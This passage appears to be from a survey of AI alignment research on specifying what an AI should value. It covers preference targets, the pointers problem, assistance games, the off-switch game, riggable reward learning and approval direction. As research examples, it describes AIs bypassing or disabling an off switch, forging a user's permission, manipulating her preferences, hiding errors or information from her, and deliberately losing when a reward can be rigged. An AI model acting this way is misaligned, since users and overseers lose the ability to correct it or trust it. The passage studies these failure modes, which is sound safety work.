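| Her words | Refuses or orders, depending on which instruction counts | It follows the wording too literally, and refuses to order a cake for her guests |
| Her choices | Orders | It treats a bad habit as her aim and makes the habit easier to keep |
| Her present desire | Orders | It keeps her tired, because her cravings are easy to satisfy |
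| Her settled preference | Refuses | It overrules her even if she has changed her mind for good reasons |
| What she would want if informed | Refuses and warns her about the salt | It serves an imaginary Alice whom nobody can question |

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares a similar list of targets. Literal obedience ruined King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. An AI can do better by working out what the speaker meant, but people can also intend something harmful or have their facts wrong.

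Choices have the advantage that an AI can observe them. But Gabriel notes that people choose things that harm them, and that people who have lived with deprivation may have learned to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone who clicks on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

Alice's craving and her wish to be healthy are both real preferences. *Constructive Alignment* describes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A goal that refers to the more lasting layers would protect Alice from her cravings, but she may have no settled preferences for an AI to find. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate rather than its death rate, although both figures give the same information.

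An informed preference would take account of the medicine. The AI has to correct the preferences it observes to find it, and somebody has to choose the corrections. Gabriel adds, following David Hume, that a well-informed and logical person could still want to harm herself or others. Some philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless aims, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which aims are worthwhile.

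Gabriel ultimately favours moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, partly because people's interests can conflict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of the values, norms and reasons behind them, not as the target. On either view, an AI helping Alice still has to decide how much weight to give her request tonight.

### The pointers problem

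Suppose the designers choose Alice's settled preference for health. Health is a category in her understanding of the world, and an AI may understand her body in quite different terms. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, where he says that people care about the actual state of the world but describe it with the latent variables of their own world models.

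In Wentworth's model, a person chooses the action a with the highest

E[u(X) | a].

Here X stands for the variables in her world model, u is how much she values each state of those variables, and E is an average weighted by how likely she thinks each state is. An AI that maximises this average will exploit her mistakes. For example, the AI might show her pictures from several possible worlds and ask her to rank them. If she gives a low rank only to the worlds where she notices a mass grave in the news, the AI may learn that she wants genocides kept out of the news. Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if she could foresee their effects.

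The AI should therefore maximise u for the true state of the world, but u is defined only over the variables in the person's model. If the AI uses her model, it will make the same bad predictions she does. If it uses its own, u may not apply to anything in it, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts. Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree", because trees form a pattern that recurs in many places and helps with prediction, so even an alien could recognise it.

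A reviewer of the essay pointed out that people revise their world models, so their values must already apply to more than one model. In the reviewer's sketch, the person starts with a loose model, and a function r assigns a reward to each of its states. Each detailed hypothesis about the world has a map ι from its states to those of the loose model, so a detailed state s has reward r(ι(s)). If Alice's loose model contains only "ill" and "well", and a hypothesis has thousands of states of blood chemistry, the map must assign each of them to one or the other. This explains how a goal can stay the same as the world model changes, but it also keeps the original categories fixed, even if one of them was a mistake.

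Demski's follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, separates the mismatch between models from several related problems. People cannot examine a whole world, so someone has to define what would count as a better human evaluation of it. Designers have to convey the goal in a small amount of information, and human behaviour is consistent with many different values. An AI that overcame these problems could still gain by manipulating people.

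Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression, which many psychologists regard as a cluster of problems that reinforce one another. The example supposes that people can understand depression only as a single hidden condition, while an AI sees the separate problems and has no concept that unites them. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between people's model and the AI's. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the AI should then recognise this rather than simply act on the best one available.

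He also doubts that the person herself would want a faithful translation. She wants the AI's judgements about depression to be accurate, and she might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's understanding of it more than her own. She partly decides what counts as a better understanding, so the right translation also depends on her preferences. The AI's estimates must match what is true by her standards, because an AI that only had to match her estimates could succeed by deceiving her.

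Demski extends the ghost example to a society whose morality rests on pleasing ancestral ghosts. A member who learned there were no ghosts might remain honest without the old justification, stop valuing honesty, or try to work out which of her values the belief had distorted. If she would not trust her first reaction, an AI that correctly predicted that reaction would still not know how to translate her values. One commenter was less worried, because most of a person's motives do not depend on any single concept and would survive its loss. That is plausible for ghosts, but losing a concept such as "person" or "suffering" would be harder.

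### Telling preferences from mistakes

An AI that serves Alice's preference for health has to treat her eating fast food as a mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour cannot establish that such a choice is a mistake, even for an AI that knows what she would do in every situation and prefers simple explanations.

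They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is her policy for every situation. If Alice cooks when she is rested and orders fast food when she is tired, all of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
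|---|---|
| Health | Sensibly when rested and badly when tired |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | She follows π whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what π prescribes, for 1 point each time | She takes the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid what π prescribes, at −1 point each time | She takes the lowest immediate reward |
| Illness | As in the row about health, but she always aims at the opposite of what she wants |

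The row about illness comes from negating both the planner and the reward function. Let −p be the planner that negates any reward function before acting on it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of an explanation, so an AI cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether Alice wants to be healthy or ill.

The three explanations between health and illness are also simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any explanation that fits, a program can apply p to R to get π, and a few more lines can turn π into any of the three. They are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.

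Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But these biases help produce behaviour, so the shortest explanation might have to describe them too. Even if it does, the explanation with the reversed signs would be about as short.

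Watching Alice for longer would not help, because every explanation in the table predicts the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that Everitt and colleagues' theorem about corrupted rewards also applies here, unless the AI can assume something about her planner.

Yet people often agree about what someone wants and where she is going wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants and ways of reasoning are plausible, and that these beliefs did not come from observation alone. Designers would have to give an AI similar assumptions. A commenter on Demski's essay suggested that people understand others partly by reusing their model of themselves. Someone who wants to be happy would then find it unnatural to suppose that everyone else wants to be unhappy and keeps failing at it.

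### Means and ends

An AI can also misread a sensible choice. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like them better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that understood her reason would look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight confusion between means and ends can lead to very bad behaviour.

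They distinguish the reward r of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its value V, which also counts the rewards it leads to. A learned reward function r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV.

In their example, an agent begins in an ordinary state worth 0. It has to pass through a means worth −1 to reach an end worth M, and then it returns to the ordinary state. It can stay at the means indefinitely, but at each step in the ordinary state it has a small chance ε of leaving. If M is 20 and ε is 1%, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average. The table shows what happens if the learned reward function scores the means at +1 and is otherwise correct.

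| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on to the end every time | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stays at the means forever | −1 | 1 |

With these numbers, a β of just over 6% is enough to make the agent stay at the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Standard methods can easily produce such a reward function. They usually assume that people compare two pieces of behaviour by the rewards within them, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this when comparing single steps, a standard method with unlimited data can learn V instead of r.

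Something similar seems to have happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist might keep asking a patient to resist washing his hands for one minute and never move on to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop. But their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general version to future work.

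### Preferences that the AI can change

An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. This would horrify Alice as she was when she first asked for help. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of such cases, called the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP).

An ordinary Markov decision process has states s, actions a, probabilities for the next state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's action can affect both the world and the person, so the model gives the probability of each combination of next states:

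T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. Normal Bob scores each showing at −100 and believer Bob scores it at +100, with doing nothing set at 0. If Bob starts out normal, three showings in a row earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by his evaluations at the time, −300 by his initial preferences, and 300 by his final ones.

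In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Carroll and colleagues use such cases to test eight notions of alignment.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The AI converts Bob, because he soon approves |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI may do anything to Bob that he approves of afterwards |
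| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the AI keeps him one; it also makes Derek a poet and keeps him miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on that development, and may still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if her preferences develop as they would have without the AI | The AI often has to do nothing |
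| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still offer clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state she could reach | The AI often has to do nothing |

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under each of the person's possible reward functions. Among these policies, the AI picks one that it cannot improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. In Bob's case, the AI can only do nothing.

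Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary training from human feedback to final reward, because people judge an answer after it may have influenced them. They also show that changing how far ahead the AI looks does not fully solve the problem. Converting Bob raises the AI's reward only from the third step, so a shorter horizon protects him. But clickbait raises the reward immediately, and an AI has to look further ahead to see that it loses the user's trust.

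Demski considers two of the same options. An AI that always serves the person as she is now has little reason to change her, but its goal changes whenever she does. An AI that serves the person as she was when she switched it on has a more stable goal, but it might manipulate her later self or prevent her from shutting it down. He also discusses an idea he attributes to Armstrong, in which the AI plans as though it could not manipulate her. If Sally and Ben hear the same message, the AI might have to treat only Sally as immune to it. It would then plan for them to react differently, though they will react alike.

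Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change, so learning more would not help it settle the disagreement between Bob's two selves. They also assume that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which is doubtful for an assistant that someone already relies on. Their examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often. The reward functions in their model also cannot directly score a change from one cognitive state to another, so the model cannot directly represent an objection by Bob to the conversion itself.

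Some changes in people's answers may not be changes of preference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analyzed the answers of 404 people who chose, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When cases were repeated, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often in difficult cases. Some came to consider fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of tiredness, and that it is hard to tell the two apart from choices alone.

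The preferences of whole societies also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants that adapt to each user's current preferences fail to account for these changes. It extends the work of Carroll and colleagues from one person to a population.

*Constructive Alignment* also builds on the DR-MDP, but proposes regulating how an AI influences preferences instead of choosing one set of preferences to satisfy. Under its criteria, a person's values should develop coherently, with her considered approval and on the basis of good information, while the AI avoids manipulating her and leaves her more capable of acting for herself. These criteria use facts that the numbers in a DR-MDP leave out. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's case could equally describe an influence that most people would welcome. The quality of the information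 would help distinguish the two. The criteria are less helpful for Derek, who would give his considered approval before becoming a poet and withdraw it afterwards.

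## Treating human signals as evidence about a fixed preference

Even after designers have settled which of a person's preferences the goal should refer to, the AI can learn about that preference only through signals such as words, choices and button presses, and it might be able to fake them all. Several researchers have proposed removing the motive for faking by having the AI use signals to find out what its goal is, without making the signals part of the goal. Similarly, a doctor uses a thermometer to learn whether a patient has a fever, and she gains nothing by dipping it in iced water.

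### An early version

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called his version external reference semantics. To remove an AI's motive to resist correction, he proposed that it treat its goals as uncertain hypotheses about something outside itself, which he called Friendliness. He compared three ways in which an AI might state its goal:

| The AI is trying to achieve... | Result |
|---|---|
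| whatever its concept of Friendliness contains | It can replace the contents with something easier |
| a particular list, such as "fulfil requests" | It leaves the list alone but resists corrections to it |
| the outside thing that the list approximates | It accepts corrections as information |

In the third case, the programmers' statements are evidence. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is 90% sure that something is Friendly and has expectations about what its programmer will say:

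| | "It is Friendly" | "It is unfriendly" | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this if it is Friendly | 80% | 0.01% | 19.99% |
| Chance of this if it is unfriendly | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| AI's new probability that it is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.1% | 95.24% |

If the AI typed "It is Friendly" itself, the words would appear whether or not they were true, so the AI should still give them a 90% probability of being true. The AI also has a reason to keep listening, because more information could improve its description of Friendliness. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting that description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being Friendly.

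Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. If the programmers' statements only raise or lower those probabilities, the goals will probably become proxies for whatever signal adjusts the probabilities. The AI has to understand a statement as coming from someone who knows something about Friendliness. In his design, the AI would believe this because the programmers had told it so. He acknowledged that this was circular but did not consider the problem fatal.

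### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned a similar idea into a mathematical model now called an assistance game. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that adopted the goal it inferred might watch a person make coffee every morning and start wanting coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's aim is always to get the person what she wants.

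At each step, the person and the robot see the state of the world s and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

The parameter θ represents the person's preferences. It is fixed before the game starts, and only she knows it. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates it when she acts:

P(θ | a_H) ∝ P(a_H | θ) · P(θ).

In the robot's model of the person, P(a_H | θ) is the probability that someone with preferences θ would act as she did. The reward depends on the true θ, not the robot's estimate of it, so the robot benefits from making its estimate more accurate but gains nothing by shifting it toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

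The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with no idea of θ would conclude that she preferred paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot learns that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot can interpret her choice correctly only if it knows whether she is teaching or just working.

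The same approach can apply to a goal that designers have written down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as an observation about what the designer wants. The designer chose it with certain situations in mind, so it is weaker evidence of what they want in other situations. If a robot meets a type of terrain the designer never considered, it should treat the value of crossing it as uncertain and plan cautiously.

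### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide whether to switch it off.

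| The robot's choice | Result if she would allow the action | Result if she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average, and so is switching itself off. If the robot waits, she allows the action when U is positive, which happens half the time and yields 1/2 on average. Otherwise she presses the switch, which yields 0. Waiting is therefore worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on average.

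Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The advantage over the better alternative is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]}.

This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. The table below adds a more confident robot, which thinks U lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and a person who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time.

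| The robot's belief about U | Act without asking | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Between −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The more confident robot should bypass her if she errs more than 10% of the time. This can be the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot that is confident and wrong would also bypass a competent adult.

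Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

The proof also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. If the robot can see a danger that she can't, and has no way to warn her, bypassing her may serve her better even if she reasons perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also assumes the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

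### Why forging a signal gains nothing

If the robot in the first example jammed the switch or forged the woman's permission, the action would go ahead whatever it was worth to her, and its average value would be 0 instead of 1/4. A robot rewarded for each permission would gain by forging it, but the robot in the assistance game would not, because the signal is useful to it only as information and a forged permission carries none.

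Everitt and colleagues used their causal diagrams to reach a more general version of this result. They considered an agent that tries to maximise the intended reward and learns about it from data provided by a user. Under assumptions like those they made for private reward functions, the agent's only motive for influencing the data is to make it more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent would go to the user first if it knew that her corrections were trustworthy. This motive can still be harmful, since an agent could also get more information by forcefully interrogating her.

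The result depends on θ staying fixed. Suppose the robot could persuade the woman to value any action at 1 and was scored by her new preferences. Persuading her would be worth 1, four times as much as waiting for her honest decision. Scoring the robot by her original preferences removes that gain, but then the robot must keep serving them even if she later changes her mind for good reasons.

The robot's model of how people produce signals also has to be right. If the model leaves out the effect of nagging, the robot will mistake a nagged "yes" for a sincere one. But it won't nag the person to get that answer, because it doesn't expect nagging to work. A robot that predicts nagging will produce a "yes" and still counts the answer as evidence is more dangerous, because it can plan what it will conclude about the person's preference and nag them to get the evidence for it.

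### Learning that an agent can steer

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In its main example, a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer decides it. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if the answer is "doctor", so the child would prefer to hear "banker".

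Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child believes about the answers | What the choice of parent affects | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | The answer in some cases, but not the 50% chance of "banker" | Unriggable but influenceable |
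| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function is a fact about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. In symbols, there must be some rule P(R | μ), giving the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that for every complete history h of actions and observations

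P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the environments. Learning is unriggable if the agent cannot change what it will learn on average. The average of the reward functions, weighted by the probability that the agent will end up with each, must be the same for every policy.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead an agent to behave very badly. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding whether it plays white or black. One reward function gives it a point if white wins, and the other gives it a point if black wins. Normally it gets the one that rewards its own victory, but before the toss it can swap them so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because white's victory is rewarded half the time whether or not the agent makes the swap. The agent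 makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

They also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. However, the reward functions in the new process may be ones that nobody would choose. In the career example, when both parents say "banker", one such process would use one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The equivalence also applies to the chess player that loses on purpose.

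A riggable process can make an agent accept a certain loss. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor":

| Parent asked | Total by the banker's reward function | Total by the doctor's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 |
| Father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher on both reward functions. But the child will be scored on the banker function if it asks the mother and on the doctor function if it asks the father, so it asks the mother and gets 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy for an unriggable process never involves a sure loss of this kind, and that every riggable process will lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

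### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with an agent that gets its reward function from a note in an envelope. If the agent must follow the note that someone wrote an hour ago, it cannot affect the contents. If it must follow the note that will be there in an hour, it can write the note itself. Their method is to have the agent follow the note that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the other note would have contained.

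A counterfactual reward is a reward function of this third kind. Designers choose a safe default policy, such as staying switched off. The agent predicts what would have happened under that policy, works out which reward function people would then have given it, and maximises that function in the real world. With D for the default policy, the rule is

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | D, μ) · P(R | h),

where the sum now runs over the histories that the default policy could produce.

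Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother farther away. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer was the correct one, and the table shows both agents' scores based on it.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner did | Its reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
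|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walked to the mother to hear what it already knew, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoided both parents and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | Asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the ordinary learner knew what the parents would say. As long as it did not ask them, its learning rule gave each career a probability of 50%, so it earned 4.9 by its own calculation. An honest assistant with this rule would have a reason not to ask its user any question if it expected an inconvenient answer.

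Everitt and colleagues point out a practical advantage of the counterfactual approach. An agent that infers θ directly needs a model of how preferences produce signals, and it cannot learn that model from experience because it never observes θ. An agent using the counterfactual approach only needs to predict what feedback people would have given under the default policy, and it can learn to do this if they would respond the same way under that policy as they do in reality.

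The drawback is that the agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made without the agent. Suppose the apricot machine brings the woman her first apricot, she has an allergic reaction, and she tells the machine to stop. If the machine had stayed off, she would never have eaten the apricot or discovered the allergy, so the note in the imaginary envelope is still a request for apricots.

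### When the model of the person is wrong

As the ambiguity between wants and mistakes showed, the AI cannot learn the link between θ and behaviour from data alone, so designers have to supply it. They commonly assume that people usually pick the better option and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Everitt and colleagues note that this assumption does not describe data the agent has tampered with, since a corrupted signal need not resemble a sensible choice. A wrong model can also make the agent dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. If Yudkowsky's AI believed that its programmer was equally likely to type "It is unfriendly" whether or not that was true, the warning would leave its 90% confidence unchanged.

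Cohen and colleagues raise a problem beyond errors in the model. The ambiguity they found between the box and the camera also arises here, because the woman's behaviour fits both a θ that values button presses and one that values apricots. The result about forgery assumes that the AI is uncertain about θ and wants to learn it. If the AI concludes that θ values button presses, pressing the button achieves the goal rather than forging evidence about it.

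Designers could exclude such values of θ from the start. This would answer Cohen's objection within the model, and it is an advantage over a plain reward signal, which comes with no account of what it is evidence about. But the designers would then have to specify preferences about apricots in terms of the AI's own world model, so they would again have to find the apricot in that model. The counterfactual approach has a similar gap. Armstrong and colleagues note that if an agent learns by asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent".

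### Hiding things to help

Even an assistant with a correct model may interfere with what a person observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither the assistant nor the person sees everything. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the person more information.

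In one example, treating human signals as evidence about a fixed preference gives a better result than RLHF, which can reward an agent for hiding errors. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a computer where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she should not run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run the experiment only when the installation succeeds, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on even though this reveals its failures.

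Emmons and colleagues also found three reasons for an assistant with exactly the user's goals to interfere:

- It may know something that it has no other way to tell her. If only some of ten versions of CUDA will work with her other software, it can hide the rest from the list she chooses from.
- It may want to learn her preferences. She has to choose between two computers that both lack graphics chips, and the assistant makes it appear that one has them. Her choice shows which kind it should pick for her in future.
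- It may expect her to make fewer mistakes with less information, so it shows her a summary instead of the full manual.

One of two settings is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The manual reveals the exact values, while the summary reveals only which setting is better, so a person who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4. In the model of human error that Emmons and colleagues use, a person picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in value. With the summary, she is right 98.2% of the time, for an average of 3.93. With the manual, she is right 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73.1% when it is 1, for an average of 3.86. The assistant's only reason for withholding the manual is this model of her errors, so if she would in fact read the manual correctly, withholding it deprives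 her of information with no benefit.

The first two reasons no longer apply if the user and the assistant can communicate freely. Emmons and colleagues add that she can learn more from a shortened list than from the full one if she knows the assistant's rule for shortening it. They proved that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's overall policy doesn't reduce her information, although she may have to behave unnaturally. In practice, communication takes effort and people rarely know an AI's exact policy. A user who sees a shortened list cannot easily tell whether the assistant removed versions that would fail or versions that would expose its mistakes.

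### The cost of the calculation

General methods can take doubly exponential time to find the best strategies for two players who each have private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are much easier if θ is the only private information, because the robot then needs to track only the state of the world and its beliefs about θ. This reduced problem can still be very hard. When the two sides also see different parts of the world, as in the games that Emmons and colleagues study, the general difficulty returns.

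Counterfactual rewards require the agent to predict a world without it as well as the real one, and the two worlds become less alike over time. After ten years of use, the apricot machine would have to work out what its owner would want after ten years without it. If the imaginary note is read soon after the agent is switched on, the prediction is easier, but the agent learns nothing from what she wants later.

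*AssistanceZero* proposes training assistants with assistance games instead of RLHF, arguing that these games account for the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goal and for how the assistant and user work together. An assistant trained this way would only approximate the best strategy, so the proofs about forgery would not automatically apply to it.

Making a learning process uninfluenceable also conflicts with letting people repair it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the agent to plan as though its present learning process will never change, so that it has no reason to encourage or prevent a modification. If the inference started to cause problems, users could then replace it with a process that returns the current reward function, and the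 agent would stop trying to work out what they really wanted.

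## Judging plans by present human approval

An agent in an assistance game still plans ahead to satisfy a preference, so an error in its model of that preference can affect everything it does. An approval-directed agent instead chooses each action by how a person would rate it now. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, developed this idea in the 2010s. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he proposed that the agent pick the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), which is how good its operator would consider the action "upon reflection".

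The machine with the bruised apricot shows the difference. It could point out the bruise, or it could spend this evening convincing the woman that bruises are a sign of quality and deliver the apricot tomorrow. Her ratings out of 10 might be:

| Plan | Her rating tomorrow, after the plan | Her rating of the plan now |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the apricot and point out the bruise | 6 | 6 |
| Deceive her about bruises, then deliver it | 9 | 1 |

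A machine that plans to win a person's future approval will deceive her to get it. An approval-directed machine avoids this because it judges plans by her present approval, before any deception has taken place. An observation-utility agent avoids editing its utility function for a similar reason, since it judges the edit by its current function. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski presents approval direction as the corresponding answer to the hard problem of wireheading.

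The low rating of 1 depends on her understanding the plan. If she knew it only as "tell her some facts about apricots", she might give it an 8.

Christiano's *Act based agents* covers a wider family of agents, including also those that do what their user would do. He argued that such agents tolerate errors well, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that a user would not approve of being killed. An agent with a roughly correct model would ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and her answers would gradually improve the model. This is a good argument about small errors, but a learned model could also be badly wrong. For instance, it could predict from her past ratings that she approves of whatever increases some simple quantity.

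### The stand-in and its limits

Demski asks whether designers can trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how an approval-directed agent could compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes (March 2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains why both difficulties are hard to avoid. IDA (iterated distillation and amplification) is a set of methods that Christiano proposed for building these agents. Byrnes doubts that the methods would work well.

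The agent needs a learned model that predicts a person's ratings, because no real person could rate every plan it considers. Byrnes points out that a person going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so AI systems doing a useful amount of work would probably need billions or trillions of ratings. Their plans would also be expressed in terms of a world model that people cannot read.

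Errors in the stand-in matter more as the agent considers more options. Suppose the stand-in wrongly gives the highest rating to one bad action in 10,000, with each error independent of the others. An agent choosing among 10 actions has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such an error, while an agent choosing among 100,000 is almost certain to encounter one.

Even a perfect model of a human supervisor can only rate plans that the supervisor could rate herself. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A supervisor who has never heard of these cannot rate the plan. A commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated supervisor can follow, since the AI must have built the concept out of simpler ones. This could help if the explanations are honest, but training might also favour explanations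 that only seem clear.

### Pride in honesty

Byrnes argues that human pride is a working example of approval direction, though he does not solve these problems. He imagines a man called Alex who admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and may be confident that he could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh disapproving of it, and this puts him off. The praise he could later get from the real Hugh does not outweigh this, although Byrnes accepts that some other motive might.

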